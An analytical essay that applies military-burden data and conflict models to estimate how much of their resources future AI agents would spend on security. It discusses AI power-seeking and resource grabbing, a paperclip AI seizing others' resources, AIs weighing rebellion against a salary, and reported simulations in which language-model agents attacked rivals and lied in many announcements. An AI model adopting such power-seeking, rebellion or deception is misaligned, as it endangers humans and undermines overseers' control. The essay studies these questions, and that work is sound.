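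Hirshleifer's "paradox of power" is that a poorer side in a conflict can improve its position relative to a richer one. *The Paradox of Power* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 2008) reports that the richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough.

Ukraine and Russia partly fit this pattern. Russia's economy is about twelve times as large, so if both countries spent the same amount, Ukraine's burden of 40 percent would correspond to only 3.3 percent for Russia. Russia's actual burden was 7.5 percent. The model correctly predicts a higher burden for the smaller country but exaggerates the difference. It also has no subsistence floor, so if more than about 31 percent of both countries' output were insecure, it predicts that Ukraine would spend everything on guns and nothing on food.

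In Skaperdas's version, a country that is better at producing butter gives up more butter for each gun, so it buys fewer guns. If m is 1 and one country is twice as productive as the other, the more productive country buys about 30 percent fewer guns than its rival. Skaperdas cites as an example the steppe peoples of Central Asia, who conquered richer settled states, but he warns that the result does not hold in more general versions of the model.

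### Old weapons, future years and destruction

In the model, actors buy all their guns at once and use them once, but real weapons last for years. If a country's weapons cost the equivalent of 30 percent of a year's output and a tenth of them wear out each year, it can maintain them for 3 percent of output a year. Its rivals still face the whole arsenal, so the yearly burden may be a poor measure of the level of arms that σ and m would justify.

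Building up weapons also creates new reasons to hold back or attack. Abbink (2019) reports a laboratory game in which two players build up weapons over many rounds, and whoever has more can pay to destroy almost all of the other's future earnings. A balance of power helped keep the peace. Trade that benefited both players made confrontation less likely, but it didn't necessarily prevent a costly arms race.

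Valuing the future can also make war more attractive. In a two-period example from Skaperdas, two states have 100 units of butter to divide in each period, and each spends 20 on guns. If they settle, each gets 50 and has 30 left after subtracting the 20 spent on guns. War destroys 20 units, so each can expect only 20 from fighting in the first period. But the winner takes all the butter in the second period and no longer has to arm, so the second period is worth 50 on average after a war, compared with 30 after a settlement. Fighting is the better choice if the states value the second period more than half as much as the first. In a repeated model by the political scientist James Fearon, by contrast, states can hold arms down to the lowest level at which neither would gain by suddenly arming and attacking.

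Actors arm less for a war that they expect to be destructive, because it leaves less to win. In the earlier example, two identical actors have half of their output insecure and m is 1. If war would destroy half of the contested butter, Garfinkel and Syropoulos's formulas imply that each actor would spend about 17 percent of its resources on guns when it expects to fight and 25 percent when it expects to settle. Actors in their model therefore arm more in an armed peace than in a war, the opposite of what happened in both world wars. The model compares two ways of resolving the same dispute, whereas a real war usually begins when the dispute has become more serious.

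They also find that the richer side may prefer to commit to war before anyone arms, if war is not too destructive overall but damages the loser's contested output more than the winner's. The poorer side then has less reason to arm, and the richer side can gain more from this than it loses to the destruction.

Peacetime spending also depends on how the parties bargain. In another of Skaperdas's examples, two sides divide a resource, and war would destroy some of it. If they divide it in proportion to their guns, each spends a quarter of the resource's value on arming. If they instead split equally whatever they save by not fighting, guns have less effect on each side's share. When war would destroy half of the resource, this rule halves each side's arms spending. Two pairs of states with the same σ and m could therefore have different burdens if they follow different bargaining norms.

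### A test in the laboratory

Experimenters can fix σ and m in advance and test whether people arm as much as the models predict. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer*, ran 24 experiments with 279 people who divided resources between production and conflict. The results were much closer to the equilibrium for self-interested players than to the cooperative outcome that would have earned the group the most, though they drifted somewhat toward cooperation, especially when people kept the same partner.

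*On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2013) gives exact shares for a similar game. Each of 76 participants repeatedly received points and chose how many to spend on conflict. The rest became income. If both players in a pair spent nothing on conflict, they kept their points. Otherwise, a lottery chose the winner, with each player's chance equal to their share of the pair's conflict spending. The winner could take any part of the loser's income. This corresponds to m at 1 with all output insecure, so the model predicts that players who care only about their average earnings will spend half their points on conflict.

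Everyone played ten rounds against changing opponents and ten against one fixed opponent, with half of the participants starting with each. Against changing opponents, players spent an average of 63.1 percent of their points on conflict. The average rose from 52 percent in the first round, close to the prediction, to 71.5 percent in the tenth, when about 80 percent of players spent more than half of their points. In this game, spending more than half never maximizes a player's average earnings, whatever the opponent does. Players who had been at a disadvantage tended to spend more in the next round, but those who had been ahead did not cut back to match.

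Some of the excess seems to have come from the chance to win everything. In a treatment with 44 other people, players divided income in proportion to their conflict spending instead of by lottery. They spent 57.8 percent on average, and spending did not rise over time.

Against a fixed opponent, average spending was only 38.1 percent, but few pairs were near that average. Thirteen of the 38 pairs made peace in at least half of the rounds, and they spent an average of 6.5 percent on conflict. The other 25 pairs never had a peaceful round and spent an average of 54.5 percent.

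Five of the peaceful pairs avoided conflict from the start. The others made peace only after one player had risked a round without spending anything on conflict. If the opponent then took relatively little, peace followed in the next round 44 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent if the opponent took more. These percentages come from just 33 cases.

Lacomba and colleagues' results support the model as a rough guide to how strangers behave, though people spent about a quarter more than it predicts. The results give less support for predictions about rivals who deal with each other repeatedly, as states do. The pairs with fixed opponents all had the same resources, insecure share and decisiveness, yet some spent about eight times as much on conflict as others.

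## Which restraints and pressures would carry over to AI agents

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of AI agents' security spending based on the defense burdens of states, so the inference has to combine separate literatures on military budgets, conflict models and the goals of AI systems. Its closest precedent is *Creating a Cooperative Future* (Omohundro, 2009), a talk by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro about intelligent machines that can redesign their own physical structure. He argues that a machine with no rivals would make itself compact and energy-efficient, but if two machines come into conflict, each will make itself so complicated that the other has to waste resources observing and modeling it. He calls this "Mutually Assured Distraction" and thinks the waste would give both sides a reason to seek peace. His abstract doesn't estimate the size of the waste.

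### Why an agent would protect what it has

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract those tendencies. They would do so because resources help with almost any goal. In an example from *Institutional AI* (2026), an agent that only wants to calculate digits of pi would still have reasons to gather resources and remove threats. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence because agents with very different final goals would share the same intermediate goals.

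Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory to examine this question. He represents ignorance of an agent's goals by assigning the agent random preferences over outcomes, then asks whether it would usually benefit from more power. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and one path keeps all three open while another leads only to the first. The open path is never worse, and it is better unless the agent likes the first outcome most, which has a one in three chance. But if one path leads only to the first outcome and another only to the second, nobody can predict the agent's choice without knowing its goals.

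Tarsney concludes that the claim of instrumental convergence is at least partly true but may predict little, except for agents that have a good chance of nearly absolute power. By itself, the claim doesn't favor spending 10 percent on defense over 5, because the extra spending makes some options safer and gives up others.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the argument that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity, objecting that an agent may not pursue everything that would help it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Defending what one already has is much less extreme than seeking that much power, and many people who would never rob a bank lock their doors. If most agents had scruples like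 Thorstad's, attacks would be rarer and everyone could spend less on defense, though a few aggressive agents might be enough to make the rest arm.

### Whether a state would enforce the rules

AI systems can't legally own property today, so whatever they control belongs to a person or organization that can call the police. If agents came to own wealth under a working legal system, they could rely on courts and police as firms do. The Institute for Economics & Peace's figures for private and internal security imply that an agent in the position of an average firm would bear a burden of about 2 percent, mostly through taxes. It would also pay its share of the cost of the state's army.

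Some writers want to bring AI agents under the law for this kind of reason. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AI systems with goals humans don't want would compete strategically with humans, and that existing law makes violence more likely. They propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. Guive Assadi makes a similar proposal in *The case for AI property rights*. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he distinguishes his proposal from theirs, which assumes that AI systems would still want to employ people.

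Assadi thinks AI systems with assets would hold back from seizing others' wealth for the same reason the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. Those states could change the law and would easily win a civil war, but he thinks they hold back mainly because seizing it would destroy trust in property everywhere. Each AI system would likewise risk being the next victim.

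*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, replies that AI systems could respect one another's property without respecting ours, just as nobody considers a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on property rights to protect humans. But the reply concedes that AI systems might settle on rules among themselves. If they did, they could spend little on defense against one another, whether or not humans benefited.

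Legal protection lasts only while states can detect attacks, identify the attackers and impose penalties that attackers want to avoid. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) warns that AI agents may become able to overcome the legal, technical and social constraints that normally limit opportunism. An agent that can move its copies abroad is hard to punish, and a state that depends on AI agents to run its police and army may be unable to discipline them at all. But enforcement might fail only in part. If states could no longer stop hacking but could still stop anyone from seizing a power station, much of an agent's wealth would remain secure.

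Agents without an enforcer might also create one. In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), agents run by language models competed for scarce resources and robbed each other. The robberies led to agreements in which one agent promised to obey another, until all of them obeyed a single ruler, as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes described. This is weak evidence about what independent agents would do, because language models learn from text that includes a great deal about Hobbes. The simulation also suggests that creating an enforcer may mean giving one agent control over the rest.

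### Attack and defense

If states can't protect AI agents, the agents' security spending depends on what share of output is insecure (σ), how decisive conflict is (m), how many agents contest the same output (n), and the highest burden they could sustain.

Encryption gives defenders an enormous advantage in computer security. Adding one bit to a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try but requires almost no extra computation from the defender. Omohundro generalizes this point. If some problems are much easier to set than to solve, as computer scientists believe, then a weak agent can set problems that a stronger one doesn't have the resources to solve, and the two can coexist, which would lower σ.

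But attackers rarely need to break the encryption, because they can exploit a single mistake in the surrounding software, while the defender has to fix every mistake. A forum post, *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012), argues that the economics of security favor the attacker in every field except cryptography. The post is too old to settle what would happen between advanced AI agents. Such agents could search their own code for mistakes before anyone else saw it, and could sometimes prove that a program has no mistakes of a given kind. Their rivals would have similar tools, so the result depends on whether agents improve faster at finding flaws or at removing them.

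The effect on m is just as uncertain. If a slightly better agent finds nearly every flaw first, a small lead decides the conflict and m is high. If finding a usable flaw is mostly luck, m is low.

Agents would also need physical things, including processors, power stations and the factories that make them. These are large, hard to hide, and easier to destroy than to carry off. That makes theft less attractive but doesn't protect against a rival that wants to eliminate a competitor. Omohundro once speculated in a talk about storing energy in a form that only its owner could use, though *Energy encryption*, a blog post about the talk, says this seems impossible. Processors that won't run without the owner's key would be a more practical way to make captured equipment useless, but land, metals and sunlight would still be worth taking.

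### Mobilization and surprise

The Soviet Union needed two years to move 44 percent of its output from civilian to military uses. An AI agent could reassign its computers from ordinary work to defense within minutes, so it might keep only a small permanent defense. If it spent 2 percent of its output on security in normal times and 60 percent during one month every ten years, its average burden would be about 2.5 percent.

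The saving from fast reassignment disappears if the agent is defeated before it can react, much as France was in 1940. An agent that needs an hour to detect an intrusion gains nothing from mobilizing in a minute if the intruder needs only ten minutes to take control. It would have to keep its full defenses running all the time. Fast reassignment also helps less with physical weapons, because building drones takes factories, materials and time.

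Surprise can also lead each side to attack because it fears the other will. Miles Brundage describes this danger between states in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays about competition to build AI that can do most valuable human work. He warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralizing its deterrent. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken belief can be enough to prompt a strike. AI agents might judge the danger more accurately than human leaders do, but they would have less time to check.

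### Commitments that rivals can check

States under anarchy arm partly because they can't bind themselves to peace, but AI agents may be able to. If two agents could read each other's code, each could adopt a program that stays peaceful as long as the other runs the same program. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that AI systems might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or jointly build a third system to represent them. They might also merge.

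The conflict model gives an idea of what such a commitment would be worth. When half of output is insecure and m is 1, two identical agents each spend 25 percent of their resources on guns. If inspection let both disarm safely, each would gain as long as inspection took less than 25 percent of its resources. Inspection would itself count as security spending, so the burden would fall but not to zero.

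Assadi doubts that shared code would be so effective, because neural networks, the software behind current AI systems, are opaque even to the AI systems that run on them. Reading the billions of numbers that make up a network doesn't reveal what it will do in a new situation. He also considers "treaty bots", AI systems that two parties build together to enforce an agreement. One party could secretly build in a weakness that a less sophisticated party might be unable to find.

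Inspections thorough enough to confirm that a state is complying with an arms treaty may also reveal enough for a rival to plan an attack, in which case the state may prefer an arms race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites work by Coe and Vaynman that uses this problem to explain why states sign so few successful arms treaties. The problem could be worse for AI agents, because an agent that opens its code to a rival exposes every flaw in it. The rival also can't easily confirm that the agent runs the inspected code, or that it has no other copies elsewhere.

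Agents that can't inspect each other perfectly might therefore agree to keep some arms. In the same example, if both disarm completely, an agent that secretly builds a tiny arsenal can seize all the insecure output and raise its consumption from 1 to nearly 1.5. If both instead keep arms worth 10 percent of their resources, a cheater can raise its consumption at most from 0.90 to about 0.97. The agents then spend 10 percent of their resources on arms instead of 25, and they don't have to detect every hidden weapon.

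### Copies and backups

An AI agent can keep copies of itself in many places, which a state can't do with its population. Destroying one data center wouldn't destroy such an agent, so it has less to lose from any single attack and less reason to pay for protecting each site.

Copies don't protect the agent's processors or electricity, however, and a backup can do very little without them. Copies can also make an agent easier to attack. A rival that steals one can test attacks on it in private until one works, then use that attack on all the others, since identical copies share the same flaws. An agent could vary its copies to avoid this, but they would take more work to maintain and their goals might drift apart. Backups might also make an agent more willing to start a fight, because it expects to survive.

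### A lower subsistence floor

Unlike a state, an AI agent has no population to feed. It needs electricity, cooling and replacement parts, and it can pause any work that isn't urgent. If upkeep took 10 percent of its output, it could in principle spend 90 percent on a conflict, compared with Japan's peak of 76 percent in 1944. The conflict model predicts that a much poorer side may spend everything it has on guns. That is implausible for a country, but less so for software that can stop its other work for a year.

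An agent would have to meet human subsistence needs if it depended on human workers to run mines and power stations, or if its purpose was to look after people. Agents with lower subsistence needs could spend a larger share of their resources on security, but they wouldn't necessarily choose to. Low subsistence needs would matter mainly in an extreme conflict, where they would let agents exceed any defense burden on record.

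### How many rivals

In the conflict model, each agent spends more when more agents contest the same output. A single dominant agent would have no AI rivals to arm against, and *If Anyone Builds It* describes such dominance as plausible.

*If Anyone Builds It* counts all copies that work toward the same end as one AI, so a million running copies of two systems might amount to only two rivals. But copies that serve different owners could have conflicting goals from the start. Copying is also so easy that new rivals could appear much faster than new states do. Mergers and alliances would reduce the number of rivals, provided their members trusted each other enough not to arm against one another.

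### Retaliation

Nuclear weapons restrain states because a country that suffers a devastating attack can still destroy the attacker. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that advanced AI is unlikely to change this. A first strike would have to destroy nearly all of the defender's weapons without a realistic rehearsal, while the defender could use decoys, move its forces at random and keep its systems off networks.

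His argument concerns states that already have nuclear weapons. AI agents might have no equivalent, in which case an attacker that won quickly would lose little. Punishment also requires knowing who attacked. Mueller points out that an attacker may be able to hide its responsibility for sabotage or a cyberattack, and AI agents would presumably use both heavily. A higher chance of attack has the same effect in the model as a larger insecure share.

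Agents might find substitutes, such as a hidden copy that could wait and retaliate later, or equipment set to destroy itself if captured. Such threats would be easier to believe if the agent couldn't change its mind. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experimental research suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because humans have less control over them. But automation would also make an accidental retaliation harder to stop.

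The table collects the likely effects, assuming that no state protects the agents.

| Difference from states | Likely effect | What could reverse or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption and useless loot | Lowers σ | Software flaws; attacks meant to destroy |
| Cheap search for software flaws | Raises σ; may raise m | Defenders find and fix flaws first |
| Fast mobilization | Raises the ceiling; lowers normal spending | Surprise attacks, which raise m |
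| Inspectable code | Lowers σ by making attack less likely | Opaque networks; inspection reveals flaws |
| Merged goals | Lowers n | Mistrust within the merger |
| Copies and backups | Lowers σ | Shared flaws; stolen copies |
| Low subsistence floor | Raises the ceiling | Dependence on human workers |
| Cheap creation of new agents | Raises n | Copies keep the same goal |
| No assured retaliation | Raises σ by making attack more likely | Hidden copies; automatic retaliation |

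The higher ceiling is the best supported of these effects, because it follows from not having to feed anyone. It is much harder to predict whether σ and m would rise or fall, and the answer greatly affects the burden. If the burden starts at 2.5 percent, with σ at 5 percent and m at 1, doubling both σ and m raises it to 9.5 percent, and halving both lowers it to 0.6 percent.

### Language models in simulated conflicts

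*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini in 320 games about conflict. In each period, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The instructions ranked the outcomes from best to worst as attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and staying peaceful while under attack. Games without an attack stopped after ten periods, but agents knew this in only one version. The last column below is calculated from Chupilkin's counts of attackers.

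| Version of the game | Games that ended in war | Agents that attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 65% | 49% |
| Two agents that could exchange messages | 42.5% | 26% |
| Three agents | 81.3% | 62% |
| Two agents that knew the game had ten periods | 100% | 83% |

Adding a third agent makes war more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, since any of the three can start it. But individual agents also attacked more often when there was a third, which suggests they responded to the additional threat. Attacks were less common when agents could exchange messages, although nothing bound them to what they wrote. In one game, an agent proposed that each side announce any attack a turn in advance, so that neither had to fear a surprise.

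War followed every time the agents knew when their interaction would end. In the last period, an agent has no future cooperation to protect, so it expects an attack. That expectation removes the reason for restraint in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. AI agents that expected to coexist indefinitely wouldn't face this problem, but agents that knew when their owners would replace them might.

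Sonnet never attacked in the basic game or the one with messages, while 96.3 percent of GPT-5's games across all versions ended in war. In the basic game, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, before the agents had any experience with each other. Agents in the game can't buy defense and have no output to give up, so it measures willingness to attack rather than a defense burden.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to a choice between guns and butter. Twenty agents run by GPT-5 Mini each began with 15 industrial blocks and 5 military ones, and could use their industry to produce more of either. If an agent with 8 military blocks attacked a neighbor with 5, it would lose 5, keep 3 and seize up to 3 industrial blocks. Industry and armies also used up a shared environment, and everyone lost if it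 ran out. The researchers falsely told the agents that they could restore the environment.

When agents could see their neighbors' holdings, attacks almost tripled, yet the environment lasted longer and the average survival rate stayed at 55 percent. The researchers then let agents announce whether they planned to attack. The environment ran out in 7 percent of games, down from 40 percent, but the survival rate also fell, from 65 to 35 percent. Attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per game. With 20 agents each able to attack once per turn for 40 turns, the agents made over two fifths of the 800 attacks possible, even though most of them didn't survive to the end.

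Agents lied in 44 percent of their announcements when they had no permission to lie and in 65 percent when they did, usually by threatening an attack that never came or by attacking someone else. They promised peace and then attacked in at most 2 percent of announcements. A record of each neighbor's past honesty reduced these betrayals further but hardly changed the number of attacks. The study used one model and identical starting positions, and the false belief about the environment may have encouraged agents to use it up. Bhandary and colleagues don't report what share of output went to the military, so their results can't be converted into a defense burden either.

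Earlier work also suggests that AI agents tend to arm. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Rivera and colleagues in which eight agents played countries in simulations that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. Every model they tested was prone to arms races, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

Simulated choices by current models differ from budgets set by agents that own resources. A model that loses a game loses nothing it could have used for its own purposes, and it may be imitating the generals and game theorists in its training data. Its choices can also depend on details unrelated to security. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) asks a model to advise a country that can launch nuclear weapons without any risk of retaliation, after nine rounds of escalation. Only the language of the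 prompt varies, and judging by the paper's full title, the model is less likely to recommend a strike when prompted in Japanese.

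## Estimating the share for AI agents, including those with satiable goals

The conflict model can estimate a defense burden from assumptions about AI agents. When decisiveness (m) is 1, each of n identical agents spends σ(n − 1)/n of its resources on guns, where σ is the insecure share of output. The table applies this formula to four scenarios.

| Scenario | Agents | Insecure share | Burden | Closest historical case |
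|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly secure property | 2 | 5% | 2.5% | The world in 2025 |
| Armed rivalry | 5 | 30% | 24% | Israel in the 1970s; estimates for North Korea |
| Two-agent anarchy | 2 | 100% | 50% | Major powers in the Second World War |
| Ten-agent anarchy | 10 | 100% | 90% | None |

All the inputs are assumptions. Nobody has measured the insecure share of an AI agent's output. The 5 percent in the first row is the value that makes the formula reproduce SIPRI's figure for the world, so the match isn't evidence that AI agents would spend 2.5 percent.

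The historical cases show that states have borne such burdens, but they don't show that the formula explains why. Israel, for example, didn't face four identical rivals contesting 30 percent of its output. No state has sustained a burden close to 90 percent. The highest in Harrison's figures is Japan's 76 percent in 1944, shortly before its economy collapsed.

Small changes in the assumptions have large effects on the results. In the armed rivalry, the burden falls from 24 to 15 percent if there are two agents instead of five, and to about 14 percent if there are still five agents but m is 0.5. If m is 2, the formula gives 39 percent, which can't be an equilibrium because it exceeds the insecure share.

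The average burden across the scenarios depends heavily on the unlikely ones. For example, probabilities of 70, 20, 9 and 1 percent, in the order of the table, give an expected burden of about 12 percent, nearly five times the burden in the most likely scenario. These probabilities are also invented, but any set that includes a modest chance of anarchy has the same effect.

### What a burden costs over ten doublings

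How long a burden lasts can matter more than its size. Suppose an agent spends a share g of its output on defense and reinvests the rest, for example in processors and power stations, and its growth rate is proportional to the share it reinvests. The burden then lowers its growth rate by the fraction g. In the time an unarmed agent would double its output ten times, the armed agent doubles its output only 10(1 − g) times, so it ends up with 2^(−10g) times the unarmed agent's output.

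With a defense burden of 2.5 percent, an agent's output at the end of the period is about 16 percent lower than an unarmed agent's. At 24 percent it is less than a fifth as large, and at 50 percent it is one thirty-second as large. At 90 percent, output doubles only once and ends up at 1/512 of the unarmed agent's. Defense spending also continues to come out of this smaller output, so an agent with a burden of 50 percent has only half of it left for other uses, or a sixty-fourth of what an unarmed agent would have.

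The burdens of the world wars lasted only a few years, in economies that took decades to double. If output doubles every 20 years, spending half of it on defense for four years forgoes a tenth of a doubling, which leaves output about 7 percent lower. The real effect was probably smaller, since governments cut consumption as well as investment. In a fast-growing AI economy whose output doubled every year, the same four years of spending would forgo two doublings and leave output 75 percent lower.

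This calculation assumes that returns to investment never diminish. In Solow's growth model they do, so the percentage loss eventually stops growing. AI agents might come closer to proportional growth than states have, because they could copy their workers as well as their machines. But they would presumably run short of energy, metals or land eventually. An armed agent would then reach the same limit as an unarmed one, only later. A burden of 50 percent would double the time needed for ten doublings, but that delay might matter little to an agent that cares about the next million years.

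Growth also gives an agent a reason to arm less now. Garfinkel and Skaperdas mention that spending on guns can reduce future as well as current consumption, but the single-period formula covers only the present. Suppose two equal agents spend 10 and 50 percent of their output on guns over a period in which output would otherwise double four times, and this spending slows their growth proportionally. The first agent's output grows about twelvefold and the second's fourfold. The first can then match the second's yearly arms spending with a sixth of its own output. Growing first and arming later works only if the rival doesn't attack in the meantime, and a rival that expects to fall behind has a reason to attack early.

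### An agent that needs 1 unit out of 100

The agents in these scenarios can always use more butter, as states can. But some AI agents might have satiable goals, which a fixed amount of resources can fully satisfy. Any resources beyond that amount would be useful to them only for security. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If so, even very capable agents could have satiable goals.

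Suppose an agent owns 100 units of resources, needs 1 for its goal, and cares only about its chance of keeping that unit. A rival attacks with 1 unit of guns. If m is 1 and the agent has G units of guns, its chance of keeping the unit it needs is G/(G + 1).

| Units spent on guns | Chance of keeping the needed unit | Gain from one more unit of guns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 16.7 points |
| 9 | 90% | 0.9 points |
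| 30 | 96.8% | 0.1 points |
| 98 | 98.99% | 0.01 points |

The agent has no other use for its remaining 99 units, so it spends all of them on guns and has a burden of 99 percent. It would do the same under a weaker threat, because even if the rival had only a hundredth of a unit of guns, the agent would be very slightly safer with 99 units than with 98.

The burden here depends on the agent's wealth and doesn't indicate how dangerous its situation is. Facing the same rival, an agent with 10 units would spend 90 percent, and one with 1,000 units would spend 99.9 percent. Nor does the burden measure sacrifice. A state that spent 99 percent of its output on its military would be ruined, but this agent gives up nothing it values. The loss falls on whoever else could have used the resources it spends on security, including humans.

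The agent's absolute needs and the safety it gains from the next unit of guns are more informative. This agent needs 1 unit. Its first 9 units of guns bring its chance of success to 90 percent, while its last 50 add a single percentage point. More decisive conflict makes equal rivals spend more, but it would make a rich defender safe with fewer guns. With m at 3, 10 units would give it a 99.9 percent chance. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe contests in which one side has an advantage at equal strength, as defenders often do. If m is 1 and a defender would win nine times out of ten at equal strength, it needs only 11 units of guns to reach the 99 percent chance that otherwise takes 99 units.

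The extreme result also requires spare resources to be almost worthless to the agent. If each unspent unit is worth 1 percent as much as achieving the main goal, the agent buys only 9 units of guns. If it is worth 0.1 percent as much, the agent buys about 31. The agent spends all 99 only if a spare unit is worth no more than 0.01 percent as much as the goal. A small cost of buying and maintaining guns would also make the agent stop earlier, so a burden of 99 percent is possible, but small changes in these assumptions would lower it.

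### Would limited goals stay limited?

If Anyone Builds It's *Can the AI be satisfied* argues that an AI probably couldn't be satisfied enough to leave humans alone. People stop wanting oxygen once they have enough, but most would go on improving the world if they kept finding easy ways to do it, so their preferences as a whole are insatiable. Likewise, an AI with many complicated preferences would be insatiable if more resources could always help satisfy just one of them. An AI might also never be certain that it had achieved its goal, and keep spending resources to become slightly more confident. Or it might want to protect something until the end of time, and build defenses against aliens who could arrive millions of years from now. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could guard the car so that nobody ever painted it blue.

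All of these would lead an agent to acquire resources, but they affect its security spending differently. An agent with one insatiable preference can spend its surplus on that preference, so it faces the usual choice between guns and butter and may well spend only a few percent on guns. An agent that is never certain spends its surplus on checking, not necessarily on defense. Only an agent that wants to protect something forever would behave like the one with 99 units of guns.

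Insatiable agents may also invest heavily in power at first. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and that can take all the resources of any less powerful agent. It takes from the weakest first, then uses those resources to become strong enough to take from others. According to the paper, the resulting catastrophe only requires the AI to devote enough resources to becoming the most powerful agent, not to devote everything to paperclips. Once it is more powerful than everyone else, further power gains it nothing in this model, so the high spending could be temporary.

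An agent built to stop at "good enough" might also not stay that way. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes a satisficer as an agent that only needs its expected success to reach a set level. If its target is an expected nine paperclips, it can stop when it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten. An agent that maximizes a bounded goal would instead keep counting its paperclips. In the earlier security example, a satisficer would buy 9 units of guns and stop at 90 percent. But as the title suggests, a satisficer that can modify itself may turn into a maximizer, since a maximizer would be very likely to reach the target. The satisficer's goal gives it no reason to avoid this unless it also cares about effort or side effects.

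Formal results about resources don't settle whether an agent would collect a surplus. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that adding options can't lower the best result an agent can expect, provided its old options remain available at the same value and no extra cost. But new options may not improve that result either, and in practice resources can be expensive or bring constraints and risks. Tarsney compares this to free information, which never takes away a choice because an agent can always ignore it. Information is almost never free, but he thinks such idealized results can still approximately describe many real situations. The idealization matters a great deal for an agent with a satiable goal, because the benefit of a 100th unit is tiny and even a small cost of acquiring or holding it could outweigh that.

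### Giving up the surplus

An agent that needs only 1 unit could leave the other 99 unclaimed. It might lose little safety by doing so, because it would have little worth stealing. Suppose it keeps 1 unit for its goal and spends 1 unit on guns, and an insatiable rival considers attacking to seize the unit it needs. With m at 1, the rival's first small purchase of guns brings an expected gain no larger than the cost, and each further purchase brings less. The rival therefore does best by not attacking, however rich it is. The agent then spends 1 unit on security instead of 99.

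That deters thieves but not a rival that wants to eliminate the agent, perhaps because it fears what the agent might do later. Such a rival could also take the 98 unclaimed units and turn them into guns. An agent worried about this has a reason to claim resources it doesn't need to keep others from using them.

An agent with satiable goals could instead offer a rival its surplus in exchange for peace. Because the agent doesn't value its spare units, it can offer nearly all of them. War could win the rival at most a little more, and the rival would lose some resources by fighting. There is usually a deal that both sides prefer to war, but once the rival has the resources, it may attack anyway. Handing them over in installments helps, since the rival would lose future installments by attacking. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021), in *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo*,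 study a related choice between war and a peace in which neither side arms and each keeps what it has. Their model has a single period, so there are no later transfers to lose, and peace holds only if each side prefers it to war from the start.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would neither leave resources for humans nor trade with them for resources. The AI would give up about one part in 2.2 billion of its income if it left a gap in a shell of solar collectors so that sunlight could reach Earth. The post compares this to asking someone with $170 billion for $77, which he would refuse. Humans couldn't sell the AI anything either, if it could get the same thing for less elsewhere.

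This is a strong argument against relying on the generosity of an agent that can use every bit of sunlight, but a much weaker one if the agent wants the extra light only as insurance. The point about trade still applies when a satiable agent is the weaker side. A rival that can seize the whole surplus without losses has no reason to accept 98 percent of it, so the agent has to keep enough guns to make the rival's losses from seizing it exceed the remaining 2 percent.

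Arming less could also make the agent safer by alarming its rivals less. With 9 units of guns, the agent in the example loses one attack in ten. If rivals have a 5 percent chance of attacking, its overall risk of being attacked and losing is 0.5 percent. With 99 units it loses one attack in a hundred, but if the larger arsenal alarms rivals enough to raise the chance of an attack to 60 percent, the overall risk is 0.6 percent. The larger arsenal increases the overall risk only if it makes an attack more than ten times as likely, so this argument is weak when rivals are unlikely to be alarmed or can see that the guns are purely defensive.

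Two satiable agents that each own 100 units and need 1 have nothing to fight over, but fear could still lead each to put its other 99 units into guns. Each would then have an even chance of winning a fight, the same as if both had bought 1 unit of guns. Agreeing to buy only 1 unit each would leave them just as safe and free 196 units for others. But neither agent would gain from the freed units, so they would have less reason to negotiate than two agents that wanted more butter.

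### Training AIs to be easily satisfied

AI companies might deliberately create agents with nearly satiable goals. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs so that each additional dollar is worth less to them than the one before. In its main example, an AI values w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w). This value can never exceed 1, and it reaches 0.98 at $394. Such an AI could care about anything, including paperclips, as long as it valued the resources for making them this way.

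The purpose of risk aversion is to make AIs with bad goals prefer a salary to rebellion. Suppose an AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of winning it the universe, and that humans have a 51 percent chance of keeping a promise to pay it. An AI that valued every dollar equally would demand at least about half the universe. The risk-averse AI would accept about $394, or about 10 cents a day if it discounts future payments by 10 percent a year. A much more risk-averse AI could cause a different problem, because it might prefer a 99 percent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 percent chance of earning $394.

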